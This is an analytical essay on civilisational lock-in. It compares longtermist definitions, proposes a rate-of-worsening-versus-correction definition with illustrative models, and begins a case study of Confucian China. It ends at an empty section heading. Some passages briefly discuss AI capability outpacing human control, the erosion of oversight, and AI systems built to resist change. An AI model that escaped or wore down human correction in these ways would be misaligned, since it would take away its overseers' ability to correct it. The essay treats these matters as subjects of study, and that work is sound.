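# Lock-in as a long-run risk: when conditions worsen faster than they can be corrected

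## What lock-in means and how its definitions differ

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in means that some feature of civilisation becomes fixed, or very hard to change, for a very long time. The feature might be who holds power, which religion or ideology dominates, what constitution a society lives under, or whether any people are left. Writers give most attention to value lock-in, in which the values of those with the power to shape the future become fixed. Most of the definitions date from 2020 or later, and most come from longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

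The philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives the best-known picture of lock-in. It likens present society to molten glass that can still take many shapes but may soon cool and set. The comparison rests on a claim about history, "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), one of a series of critical posts about the book on the blog Crooked Timber, lists that claim as contentious, along with the claims that society is fairly plastic today and that people can shape its future values.

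Longtermists need the idea of lock-in because most present actions will have no predictable effect in a thousand years, let alone a million. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, writes that it seems extremely hard for any present action to predictably affect what the world looks like in trillions of years, and that "lock-in" is the usual name for events that would. Human extinction is the obvious candidate. Some longtermists think it is the only one, and that the effects of everything short of extinction will eventually fade.

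MacAskill answers them in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He first questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. He argues that preventing human extinction therefore mostly affects who occupies the region, so anyone who thinks it worth doing has already judged one civilisation better than another. He sees no strong reason for them to refuse to make such judgements about other turning points in history. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly through events other than extinction or a takeover by AI, but gives no calculation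 for this figure.

Sceptics can point out that almost nothing in history has lasted. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out future lock-in, just as a roulette wheel is unpredictable until the ball settles. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023; first posted in 2022), the most detailed study of the subject, makes this argument more exact. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do.) If a society has a fixed chance *p* each year of entering a state that it will not leave, the chance that it has entered one after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly chance of one in a thousand gives about 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99 per cent after five thousand. The argument depends on *p* not shrinking towards zero, but *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a permanent decline of this kind would itself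 suggest that society had already partly stabilised.

The formula does not show that states of this kind exist. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life brings fixed values, because firms, cities and nations can outlast any person and their values often change a great deal. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its control would not last forever. This second point barely weakens the idea of lock-in, since a billion years is long enough for almost any purpose. The doubt about fixed values is more serious, and it affects which definition of lock-in one should prefer.

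### The definitions

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave an early and influential definition of lock-in as the condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a reference entry called *Value lock-in* (last edited August 2022) that also focuses on whether change is possible, but only for values. It defines value lock-in as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future of life originating on Earth.

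In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), the physicist Jess Riedel defined lock-in using the idea of a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Values are locked in if such an agency exists and its values do not change over time. Riedel argued that an AGI with stable goals could keep them permanently, and that those goals could then largely determine how the world develops.

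Another definition of lock-in requires only constancy, without reference to power or possibility. A feature *x* is locked in if it remains constant, within error bounds, from a time *t*₁ to a much later time *t*₂. The error bounds allow for small changes, so the Great Wall of China qualifies although masons have replaced many of its bricks. Researchers can measure lock-in under this definition, but they must choose *x* and the bounds case by case and find a measurable proxy for anything as hard to observe as a society's values.

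Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. Human extinction would meet this definition, as would a wave of space settlement in many directions that made global coordination permanently impossible. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as random. The definition uses this observer's probabilities instead of anyone's actual beliefs because people can be wrong about whether the range of possible futures has narrowed.

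The same paper also defines global value lock-in, which it presents as the most worrying special case. Before lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values outside it.

Finnveden defined lock-in slightly differently in a February 2023 interview with Future Matters, a newsletter on longtermism. He called it "predictable stability", meaning that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The two definitions usually agree, but a feature can become predictable without becoming stable. For example, an observer might learn today that a civilisation will pass through several forms of government and end in one particular form. Uncertainty about the final form would then have collapsed, even though the present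 government is about to fall.

MacAskill builds on the uncertainty definition, which he thinks the best available, and concludes that lock-in is then just a large amount of predictable path dependence. Path dependence is the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The idea is familiar from economics, where the stock illustration is the QWERTY keyboard, said to survive because typists learned it first, although whether it is really worse than its rivals is itself in dispute. To matter for the far future, an effect needs more than an accidental origin, and MacAskill's "persistent path-dependence" sets three conditions:

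1. The effect could easily not have occurred, had history gone another way.
2. In expectation, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation.
3. It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

The first condition excludes discoveries that somebody was bound to make soon, and the second excludes fashions. The third excludes the most. For example, a chance meeting today may change which people exist ten thousand years from now. That effect is accidental and permanent, but nobody could say whether it makes the future better or worse, so it gives nobody a reason to act.

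*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the most recent definition of lock-in: civilisation's entry into a state, or into the basin of attraction of a state, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A basin of attraction is the set of positions from which a system drifts towards the same end, just as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. A civilisation could therefore be locked in while still far from its final form.

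The rate definition instead counts a society as locked in when conditions worsen faster than it can correct them and it cannot make correction outpace the decline again.

These definitions also differ on how long lock-in must last. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay defending the view that this century may be the most important for humanity, Karnofsky (2021) uses "lock-in" for arrangements of power or ideology that hold indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts a few million years as enough for global value lock-in, provided the effect on the value of the future is substantial. The constancy definition doesn't specify a length of time.

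### Three test cases

MacAskill shows where definitions of lock-in go wrong with three examples, which also help distinguish the definitions. In the first, a ruler shapes society in a certain way and continues to do so indefinitely. The ruler could change their mind but never will. In the second, a society is confined to cycles of boom and bust. In the third, the United States and China compete over which becomes the dominant world power after the arrival of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. Whichever country wins, its system of government may later change beyond recognition.

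| Definition | Ruler who never changes course | Boom and bust | United States or China dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: almost impossible to change | Only if the ruler's own power to change things is left out | Yes, if nobody can break the cycle | No, since the winner can still change |
| EA Forum: values beyond altering | No, taken literally | No, since the cycle is not a matter of values | No |
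| Riedel: one authority, stable values | Yes, if the ruler governs the world | No | Only if the winner rules alone and its values hold still |
| Constancy within error bounds | Yes | Depends on the feature measured | No, if the system of government changes |
| *AGI and Lock-in*: fall in uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the result narrows the long-run outcomes |
| MacAskill: persistent path-dependence | Yes | Yes, if avoidable, lasting and predictable in value | Yes |
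| MacAskill and Assadi: state or basin hardly ever left | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the two winners lead to different basins |
| Rate definition | Only if damage outruns correction | Only if damage builds up from bust to bust | Not by itself |

MacAskill rejects "cannot escape" as too narrow because it excludes a ruler who alone could end the lock-in but chooses not to. He regards this as one of the central scenarios the concept should cover. The ruler also does not need permanent control at the start if a few secure years are enough to find the means of securing more, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity.

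One could defend Ord's wording by saying that change is impossible for the ruler's subjects, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that one must then specify whose options count and what those options are. Their objection is strongest in the cases they have in mind, where people build AI systems to dislike certain changes. Such a system could in one sense act differently, but its makers designed it so that it never would. Finnveden told Future Matters that in this setting it makes no sense to distinguish sharply between being unwilling to change something and being unable to. This seems right when predicting what will happen, since the outcome is the same either way. It is less clearly right when looking for remedies, because people living under an unwilling ruler can at least try persuasion.

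Boom-and-bust cycles are hard to classify under the constancy definition. If *x* is national output in a given year, output swings widely and nothing is locked in, but if *x* is the cycle itself, with bounds wide enough to include both peak and trough, the society is completely locked in. According to MacAskill, the general problem is that a definition too permissive about what counts as persistence includes cases nobody would call lock-in, while one that is too strict misses a society that keeps changing, but only within a narrow range of paths. The definitions based on uncertainty and basins handle the cycle more easily, because an observer can be sure that a society will keep cycling without knowing where in the cycle it will be in a given year.

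Only the broadest definitions of lock-in cover the contest between the United States and China. Definitions based on constancy or impossibility exclude it, because nothing need persist after one side wins except a difference in where things are heading. MacAskill thinks this case matters as much as the others, because a moment can strongly determine what eventually happens without fixing anything at the time. The example assumes that an American-led and a Chinese-led world would still differ in value after thousands of years of change, which a sceptic would deny. If both would eventually converge on the same institutions, the contest would fail MacAskill's second and third conditions, however much it mattered to people alive at the time.

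The three examples leave out a fourth case, in which competition produces lock-in without a single authority. Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes this process, in which decentralised competition might go on until the values best suited to winning became the most common, with one in which an immortal power might impose its values everywhere. Karnofsky makes a similar distinction between governments that fix whatever they like and "predictable competitive dynamics", in which military rivalry fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings. Riedel's definition excludes the competitive case because it requires a single authority, but the uncertainty definition includes it because the winning traits become predictable even though nobody chose them.

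The uncertainty definition is broad, and MacAskill concedes that it has no bright line, since nothing settles how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He accepts this and treats persistent path-dependence, which comes in degrees, as the central concept. That is reasonable for deciding where to put effort, because an event that settles half of what matters deserves attention whether or not it counts as lock-in. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular society can still recover, which is the narrower question the rate definition addresses. As the table shows, the rate definition leaves out a good deal. A tyranny that did steady harm, all of which its subjects could repair, would not meet it, however long the tyranny lasted.

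### Value and Ord's dystopias

Most of these definitions are neutral about whether lock-in is good or bad. A permanent guarantee of free speech could satisfy the constancy definition as easily as a permanent dictatorship could. Persistent path-dependence is neutral in a weaker sense, because an effect has to change the expected value of the future but may raise or lower it. The rate definition is not neutral, because it requires conditions to worsen. Under it, a society cannot be locked into something good, and anyone who applies it has to state what they count as harm.

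Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that their neutral definition does not distinguish between a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess and the settled views of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument. In both cases the future has become predictable. Finnveden went further in the interview, saying that the definition was "very much not up to the task of separating good futures from bad ones" and that future work should distinguish between kinds of stability and kinds of government.

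Ord builds a value judgement into his typology from the start. He sorts existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by what becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia gives an example of each kind.

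In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they live in. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys because the others will kill anyone who doesn't. Real cases would be less clear-cut. For example, people can exhaust a shared resource they would all rather have kept, because each gains by consuming without restraint, whatever the others do.

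An enforced dystopia is one that a small group wants and imposes on everyone else. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one, limited to one country.

A desired dystopia is harder to recognise, because most of its inhabitants approve of it. Bostrom describes a technologically advanced society that has handed more and more of its activity to digital minds, which turn out not to be conscious. Many theories hold that wellbeing requires consciousness. If they are right, nobody would be left whose welfare mattered, even if the inhabitants insisted that their lives were going very well.

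Ord's definition of lock-in fits some of his three types of dystopia better than others. "Almost impossible to change" fits the electric-shock society exactly, because everyone wants to leave and no one can do it alone. It fits the desired dystopia badly, because people stay there only because they see nothing to change. The whole population is in the position of MacAskill's ruler, who could change things but never will. Correction also fails at a different point in each type. People in a desired dystopia do not notice the damage, those in an undesired one cannot organise a response, and those in an enforced one lack the power to carry it out.

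Whether a world is a dystopia depends on the moral theory used to judge it, because the word refers to missing value. A classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it enjoyed the life of today's most privileged people for ever, because a world designed for positive experience could contain enormously more value. Someone whose ethics centres on preventing suffering may not consider Bostrom's unconscious society a catastrophe. The rate definition also depends on moral theory, since two people who measure harm differently can disagree about whether the same society is getting worse.

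Lock-in can also do serious damage without producing anything like a dystopia. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to imagine a choice about whether to form a strong world government when small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. The government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and fix a higher level of authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. To compare the options, they divide the gain from an action into two parts:

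ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids it, *x* marks the action and *b* the baseline of doing nothing. If we set *K*_b at 1 and ignore all other risks, the first part is 0.01 × 1, a gain of 0.01 from the lower chance of extinction. The second is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 0.05 from the worse world that follows. The total is −0.04, so the world government is the worse choice, although it removes the only existential risk in the example. The percentages are invented, and a large enough risk of extinction would reverse the answer. But the example shows that a person who watched only for Ord's catastrophes would miss a lock-in of this kind.

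### Whether any lock-in could be good

Karnofsky calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default" but says some kinds, such as protection of human rights, could be good. *AGI and Lock-in* goes further, arguing that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent, because if everything in a society can be changed, people who want to prevent further change could seize control. It suggests institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

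MacAskill is warier of fixing values themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he warned against locking in present Western values because nobody should think moral progress is over. If the Nazis had won the Second World War, he said, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as saying that if lock-in is coming either way, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

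Yet openness is a value too. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, notes that openness and flexibility are often controversial and that later generations may come to regret an open society. The reviewer still considers openness the most prudent way to respect the autonomy of future people. That is sensible as far as it goes, because a later generation can close an open society but may be unable to open a closed one.

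MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He hopes for a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which a safe and stable world debates what is good before it does anything irreversible. He would also accept international limits on how far one country may outgrow the rest. Hanson responds that any central power able to enforce such measures could itself lock in values, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk. Hanson expects competition to produce convergence too, but guesses that it would happen much faster under central regulation.

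Part of this dispute is about whether a society would make a conclusion permanent or a procedure for changing its mind. The neutral definitions count both as lock-in. Under the rate definition, a permanent procedure works against lock-in if it helps a society find and repair its mistakes. This resolves the verbal paradox but not Hanson's worry, because somebody has to protect the procedure, and anyone strong enough to protect it may also be strong enough to abolish it.

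MacAskill and Assadi suggest some measures that need less central power. To delay lock-in, they suggest a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space and clauses that require states to reauthorise major treaties. To improve lock-in, they suggest spreading power across the institutions likely to govern AGI, so that no single country or company predominates. The ban would still need someone to enforce it, but a treaty that lapses unless its parties renew it keeps the question open without a world authority.

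## Comparing the speed of worsening with the speed of correction

The rate definition of lock-in compares a society's rate of worsening with its corrective capacity. The rate of worsening is how much new harm or loss arises per unit of time, on a stated measure. Corrective capacity is the most harm the society can notice, agree on and undo in the same time. A society is locked in if its rate of worsening exceeds its corrective capacity and it cannot reverse this, either by repairing more harm or by causing less.

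The definition relies mainly on the requirement that the order cannot be reversed, which excludes temporary damage. An earthquake can destroy more in a minute than a country's builders can repair in a year, but the country is not locked in, because the shaking stops and the builders catch up. The definition also counts agreement as part of corrective capacity, so it treats a society that will never agree to a repair like one that lacks the tools. This avoids some of the trouble that Ord's wording has with a ruler who could change things but never will.

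No published definition of lock-in appears to compare the speed of worsening with the speed of correction. None of the definitions that MacAskill reviews in the essay for Forethought does so. The rate definition makes explicit an idea that several writers have used for other purposes, but none of them proposed the definition.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the most explicit recent comparison in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which compares the consequential capabilities of AI systems with society's capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They call the difference the capability–control gap, and it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. They acknowledge that neither capability nor control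 has an agreed measure. Control here covers only prevention; they treat recovery separately and do not define lock-in as this gap.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the ingenuity gap

David Collingridge, who studied how societies govern technology, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause.

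Controlling a technology late is difficult partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and institutions adapt to a technology, and how groups with a stake in keeping it then obstruct control. As knowledge of the harm improves, the power to act on it therefore declines. If correction needs both, it will be weak at first, stronger for a while, and then weak again.

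Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that later scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and limiting how entrenched any one technology becomes. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large plants. In terms of the rate definition, these measures protect the capacity to make corrections before anyone knows which corrections will be needed.

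The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon came closer to comparing rates in *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), where he asked whether poor countries could adapt to shortages of cropland, water, forests and other resources. By "ingenuity" he meant ideas applied to practical problems, whether technical, such as a new crop variety, or social, such as a working market. A society's requirement for ingenuity is the least it needs to keep its overall satisfaction constant despite the shortage. Its supply is what its economy and institutions deliver, which includes putting solutions into practice as well as thinking of them. A society has an ingenuity gap when its supply falls chronically short of its requirement.

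Homer-Dixon argues that scarcity can both increase and reduce the supply of ingenuity. It raises prices, which reward people who find substitutes or ways to conserve. But it can also provoke small, well-organised groups to defend their share, and they may block the reforms that would relieve the scarcity. He calls this effect "social friction". It is not inevitable, because scarcity sometimes strengthens commitment to the common good. He cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's observation that villagers in Java shared the burden of scarce cropland.

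How much ingenuity a society needs also depends on how far ahead it looks. A society that is overusing a forest can keep everyone satisfied for years, without any new ideas, by cutting into the standing stock. If it wants to keep them satisfied for a century, it may need to work out now how to live within the forest's annual growth. It can therefore seem to be keeping up when judged over ten years but falling behind when judged over a hundred.

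The Carnegie Endowment (2000) later described the gap as occurring when the requirement rises faster than the supply. This differs slightly from a shortfall, because supply can grow more slowly than the requirement and still exceed it for a long time. The rate definition compares the harm done each year with the harm that society can undo that year. How fast either figure is growing affects only what happens later.

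Homer-Dixon had no precise measure of ingenuity and described his argument as heuristic. He also recognised the objection that every generation thinks change has become too fast to manage, and most have managed well. He answered that optimists assume a society can always produce more ingenuity as easily as before, although producing it takes capital, working institutions and earlier ingenuity.

### Rate-induced tipping

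*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) examines a related mathematical problem, rate-induced tipping, in which a system's resting point remains stable throughout but moves too fast for the system to follow. Similarly, a person can carry a full cup across a room at a walk but spill it when running the same distance. Most work on tipping points instead concerns thresholds, where conditions cross a critical value and the old resting point disappears or stops being stable.

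They showed the effect in a very simple climate model that balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat. Two numbers describing how the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature shifted smoothly from one pair of values to another. When the parameter controlling the speed of the shift was 0.18 per year, the temperature fell behind its resting point and then returned to it, but at 0.19 it never returned. Both runs had the same starting and final conditions, so only the speed could explain the difference.

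The paper lists economics and the social sciences among possible applications, but does not model a society. Its simplest equations can still be used to compare the speed of worsening with the speed of correction.

### A society that is behind but not locked in

Let *D* be the damage a society has not yet corrected, *w* the new damage that arises each year, and *c*(*D*) the amount the society can correct in a year when uncorrected damage stands at *D*. If it uses its full capacity, damage changes at the rate

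d*D*/d*t* = *w* − *c*(*D*)

The numbers that follow are invented. They show how such a society could behave and estimate nothing about any real one.

The simplest assumption is that correction grows in proportion to the damage, because larger problems attract more attention and money. Then *c* = *kD*, and with *k* = 0.2 the society undoes a fifth of the outstanding damage each year. If new damage arises at *w* = 4 units a year, *D* settles at *w*/*k* = 20, where the society undoes damage as fast as it arises.

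Suppose *w* now jumps to 6. In the first year new damage exceeds correction by almost 2 units, and someone comparing the two rates would see conditions getting worse. But correction rises as damage accumulates, so the gap halves in about three and a half years and shrinks towards zero as *D* approaches its new level of 30. In this model, a larger *w* leaves the society with a larger backlog, but no value of *w* produces lock-in under the rate definition. A permanent backlog of 30 units could still satisfy the constancy definition.

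Ashwin and colleagues obtain the same expression for a system that follows a steadily moving target. The system's lag behind the target equals the target's speed divided by the speed at which the system returns to rest. The system tips only if this lag exceeds what they call the tipping radius, the distance beyond which it no longer returns.

Corrective capacity cannot grow without limit, since a society has only so many engineers, judges and working hours. But this limit does not create a point of no return unless the damage also reduces the capacity to repair it. Suppose correction levelled off at 5 units a year. Damage would accumulate while the rate of worsening, *w*, stayed at 6. Once *w* fell back to 4, the accumulated damage would shrink by 1 unit a year, whether the fall came after a decade or a century.

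### When damage weakens correction

One reason to expect this is Homer-Dixon's social friction. Another would be a drought that bankrupts the state paying for irrigation. Recent writing on AI describes similar effects on judgement and oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most consequential failure of AI safety may be the erosion of the means by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that excessive reliance on AI leaves people less skilled and less able to function without it.

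*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) expresses this argument as a formula. When *n* people delegate work to AI, the payoff to each is *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the success rate, *C* is the effort required, and *r* is the benefit of doing as others do. Once *n* passes some threshold, *P* starts to fall because errors multiply while people lose the ability to evaluate the results. The payoff can still rise if *r* is large enough, so more people may start delegating even after the results have begun to deteriorate.

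A small change to the earlier model captures this kind of erosion:

*c* = *kD*(1 − *D*/*M*)

When damage is low, correction grows with it almost as before. As *D* approaches *M*, the society loses its ability to respond. Correction stops at *M* and stays at zero beyond it, where the formula would give negative numbers. With *k* = 0.2 and *M* = 100, correction peaks at 5 units a year, when damage is 50. The table shows correction and the resulting yearly change in *D* at several levels of damage. The last column uses a higher value of *M*.

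| Uncorrected damage | Correction per year | Change at *w* = 4 | Change at *w* = 6 | Change at *w* = 6 if *M* = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | +2.2 | +4.2 | +4.2 |
| 27.6 | 4.0 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| 50 | 5.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 72.4 | 4.0 | 0 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| 90 | 1.8 | +2.2 | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | +4.0 | +6.0 | +2.0 |

At *w* = 4, correction equals new damage at two levels of damage, 27.6 and 72.4. The lower level is stable because if damage rises slightly above it, correction exceeds 4 and brings damage back down. The upper level is the point of no return. Just below it, the society still recovers slowly, but just above it, correction is below 4 and keeps falling as damage rises.

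At *w* = 6 there is no resting point, because even peak correction is 1 unit too small. Suppose *w* rises to 6 in a society at rest at 27.6. Damage takes about 35 years to reach 72.4, and the society recovers if *w* returns to 4 before then. If *w* returns to 4 after 30 years, for instance, damage stands at about 64 and begins to fall, but it takes nearly fifty years to get back down to 30. If *w* returns to 4 after 40 years, damage has reached 85 and correction has dropped to about 2.5 a year, so damage keeps growing even though the original cause has gone.

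During these 35 years, the yearly gap between worsening and correction is a poor guide to whether conditions can still be corrected. It starts at 2 units, narrows to 1 about halfway through, and widens to 2 again by the end. An observer in the fifteenth year would see the gap closing and might conclude that the response was working. The gap is the same size at the start, when a return to *w* = 4 would put everything right, as at the end, when a return to *w* = 4 is about to become useless.

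The point of no return also depends on how far the society can reduce new damage. If it can get *w* down to 2 instead of 4, the point moves from 72.4 to 88.7. Damage rising at *w* = 6 reaches that level after about 41 years, so halving the target gives the society only six more years. A society that could neither bring *w* below 6 nor increase its ability to correct damage would be locked in from the moment *w* rose, with damage still at 27.6 and most of its institutions working. Applying the rate definition therefore requires knowing both the society's current condition and how much it could still reduce new damage or improve correction.

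Homer-Dixon's optimists would object that *k* and *M* do not stay fixed, because people learn. The model partly supports this objection. If *k* grows by 1 per cent a year from the time *w* rises to 6, correction overtakes new damage after about twenty years, and *D* never reaches 45. Slow improvement can therefore prevent lock-in if it begins early and continues while damage accumulates. Homer-Dixon and the optimists disagree about whether a society under strain does keep improving.

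### Two related models

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, developed a model with the same structure to explain how a run of minor problems in an organisation can end in catastrophe. One of their cases was the 1977 collision of two airliners on Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew of one plane had been dealing with a diversion, duty-time limits, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. None was extraordinary, but each stayed on the crew's minds until they had dealt with it.

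In their model, unresolved interruptions pile up when they arrive faster than people resolve them. A moderate backlog creates stress that makes people work faster, while a large one makes them slower and more prone to error, so the rate of resolution rises and then falls as the backlog grows. They tested the model with one-minute surges of interruptions. When the surge doubled the normal rate of arrival, the simulated organisation returned to normal. When the surge was 120 per cent above normal, the rate of resolution rose briefly, then fell below the normal rate of arrival at about the seventh minute, several minutes after the surge had ended, and never recovered.

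This lends some support to the idea of a point of no return, but the evidence behind the model concerns much shorter periods than lock-in does. The model's assumption that performance rises and then falls as stress increases comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which began with experiments on mice given electric shocks, and critics dispute how widely it holds. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for urgent tasks that people must complete in minutes or hours, but acknowledge that studies of stress lasting weeks or months often fail to find the pattern. A society facing decades of damage has time to train more people and build new institutions, which the crew of an airliner cannot do.

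The link with rate-induced tipping is mathematical. Completing the square in the model with erosion gives

d*D*/d*t* = (*w* − *kM*/4) + (*k*/*M*)(*D* − *M*/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so damage can fall only if *w* is below *kM*/4, the peak rate of correction. Apart from a change of scale, Ashwin and colleagues use the same equation for one of their standard examples, with *w* as the speed at which the resting point moves. At the critical speed, the system loses "the ability to track" the resting point, though they stress that the point itself never becomes unstable.

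Their analysis also shows that the critical speed depends on where the system starts. In the society model, any starting level of damage up to 50 is safe as long as *w* stays below 5. A society that starts with 70 units of damage can withstand a *w* of at most 4.2, because that is the most it can correct at that level. Two societies with the same institutions and the same new problem may therefore have different prospects if one starts with more unrepaired damage.

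### How an error about *M* changes the verdict

All of these results assume that *M* is 100. If it is really 125, correction peaks at 6.25 units a year instead of 5, and the society facing *w* = 6 has a resting point. Its damage rises from 27.6 and settles at 50, so it is not locked in. Any *M* above 120 would prevent lock-in, so a 25 per cent error in *M* is more than enough to change the conclusion.

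The two cases look much alike at first. When damage is at 27.6, it grows by 2.0 units a year if *M* is 100 and by 1.7 if *M* is 125. The difference is clear by the time damage reaches 50, when it is still growing if *M* is 100 but has stopped if *M* is 125, but this takes well over a decade. *M* is the level of damage at which a society can no longer respond, and a society that has never been near that level has little direct evidence of where it lies. This problem would remain even if every yearly figure were exact, and measuring corrective capacity in practice raises others.

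The more favourable case is not very safe either. At *w* = 6 and *M* = 125, the resting point is 50 and the point of no return is 75. Between those points, correction exceeds new damage by at most 0.25 units a year. If *w* rose to 6.3, the resting point would disappear.

### A locked-in path

The rate definition of lock-in describes a path on which conditions keep getting worse, whereas most people probably picture a state that stays the same, such as a permanent dictatorship. If *w* stays at 6 in the original model, damage passes 72 after 35 years, reaches 100 about eight years later, and then grows by 6 units every year. Under the constancy definition, the level of damage would not count as locked in because it keeps rising, although the direction of change is fixed.

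Other writers, including MacAskill in the boom-and-bust example, allow that a path can be locked in but don't compare rates. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), a post about AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for human goals, uses "lock-in" to mean humanity getting stuck on "some suboptimal path". This usage is broader than the rate definition, because a path can be suboptimal without getting worse.

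Escaping a worsening path becomes harder each year, whereas escaping a fixed state may be no harder next year than it is now. Once damage reaches 85 in the model, the society has to cut *w* below about 2.5 before it can begin to recover, and at 90 it has to cut it below 1.8. At 100, the society can no longer repair anything, so the existing damage would remain even if all new damage stopped. Only outside help or rebuilding its institutions could then start a recovery.

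In the model, damage can grow forever, but real losses may have a limit. A fishery can lose only the fish it has, and a language only its remaining speakers. Once nothing is left to lose, conditions stop worsening, and the rate definition no longer applies even though nobody has corrected anything. The society has then passed from a locked-in path to a locked-in state, which the definitions based on constancy or impossibility describe better.

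## Confucian orthodoxy in imperial China

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's main historical example of lock-in is imperial China. The state began supporting Confucian teaching about two thousand years ago and continued, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century. Under the constancy definition, few governing doctrines have been locked in for longer. The Confucian order then collapsed during a decline that its rulers failed to reverse, so we can also use it to test the rate definition.

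During the Warring States period (roughly 475–221 BC), rival kingdoms fought for control of China and thinkers competed to advise their rulers. These thinkers are traditionally called the Hundred Schools of Thought, and MacAskill concentrates on four groups. Confucians taught self-improvement, ritual and obedience to parents and rulers. They considered it a serious crime for a son to beat his father, but not for a father to beat his son. Legalists thought people were selfish and wanted heavy punishments, a rich government and a strong army. Daoists thought it foolish to control the world through fixed social rules. Mohists argued that everyone should care about others as much as about themselves, and some of them formed armed bands to defend weak cities.

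In 221 BC the kingdom of Qin, which favoured Legalist policies, conquered its last rival and founded the first Chinese empire. In 213 BC the First Emperor ordered his subjects to hand over privately owned works of history, poetry and philosophy for burning. His dynasty fell about fifteen years after the conquest. The early emperors of the next dynasty, the Han, drew on Daoist, Legalist and Confucian ideas, and Confucians did not always fare well at court. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* repeat an ancient report that a Confucian named Yuan Gu insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager, and that the court then locked him in a pigpen to fight a boar. Within about a century, Confucians were rising to the highest offices.

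MacAskill also quotes a passage in which Confucius claims that the future can be known "even at a remove of one hundred generations", because each dynasty adopts the rites of the last with a few changes. At twenty-five years per generation, that is 2,500 years, and the state abolished the Confucian examinations nearly 2,400 years after Confucius's death.

### How the examinations reproduced the doctrine

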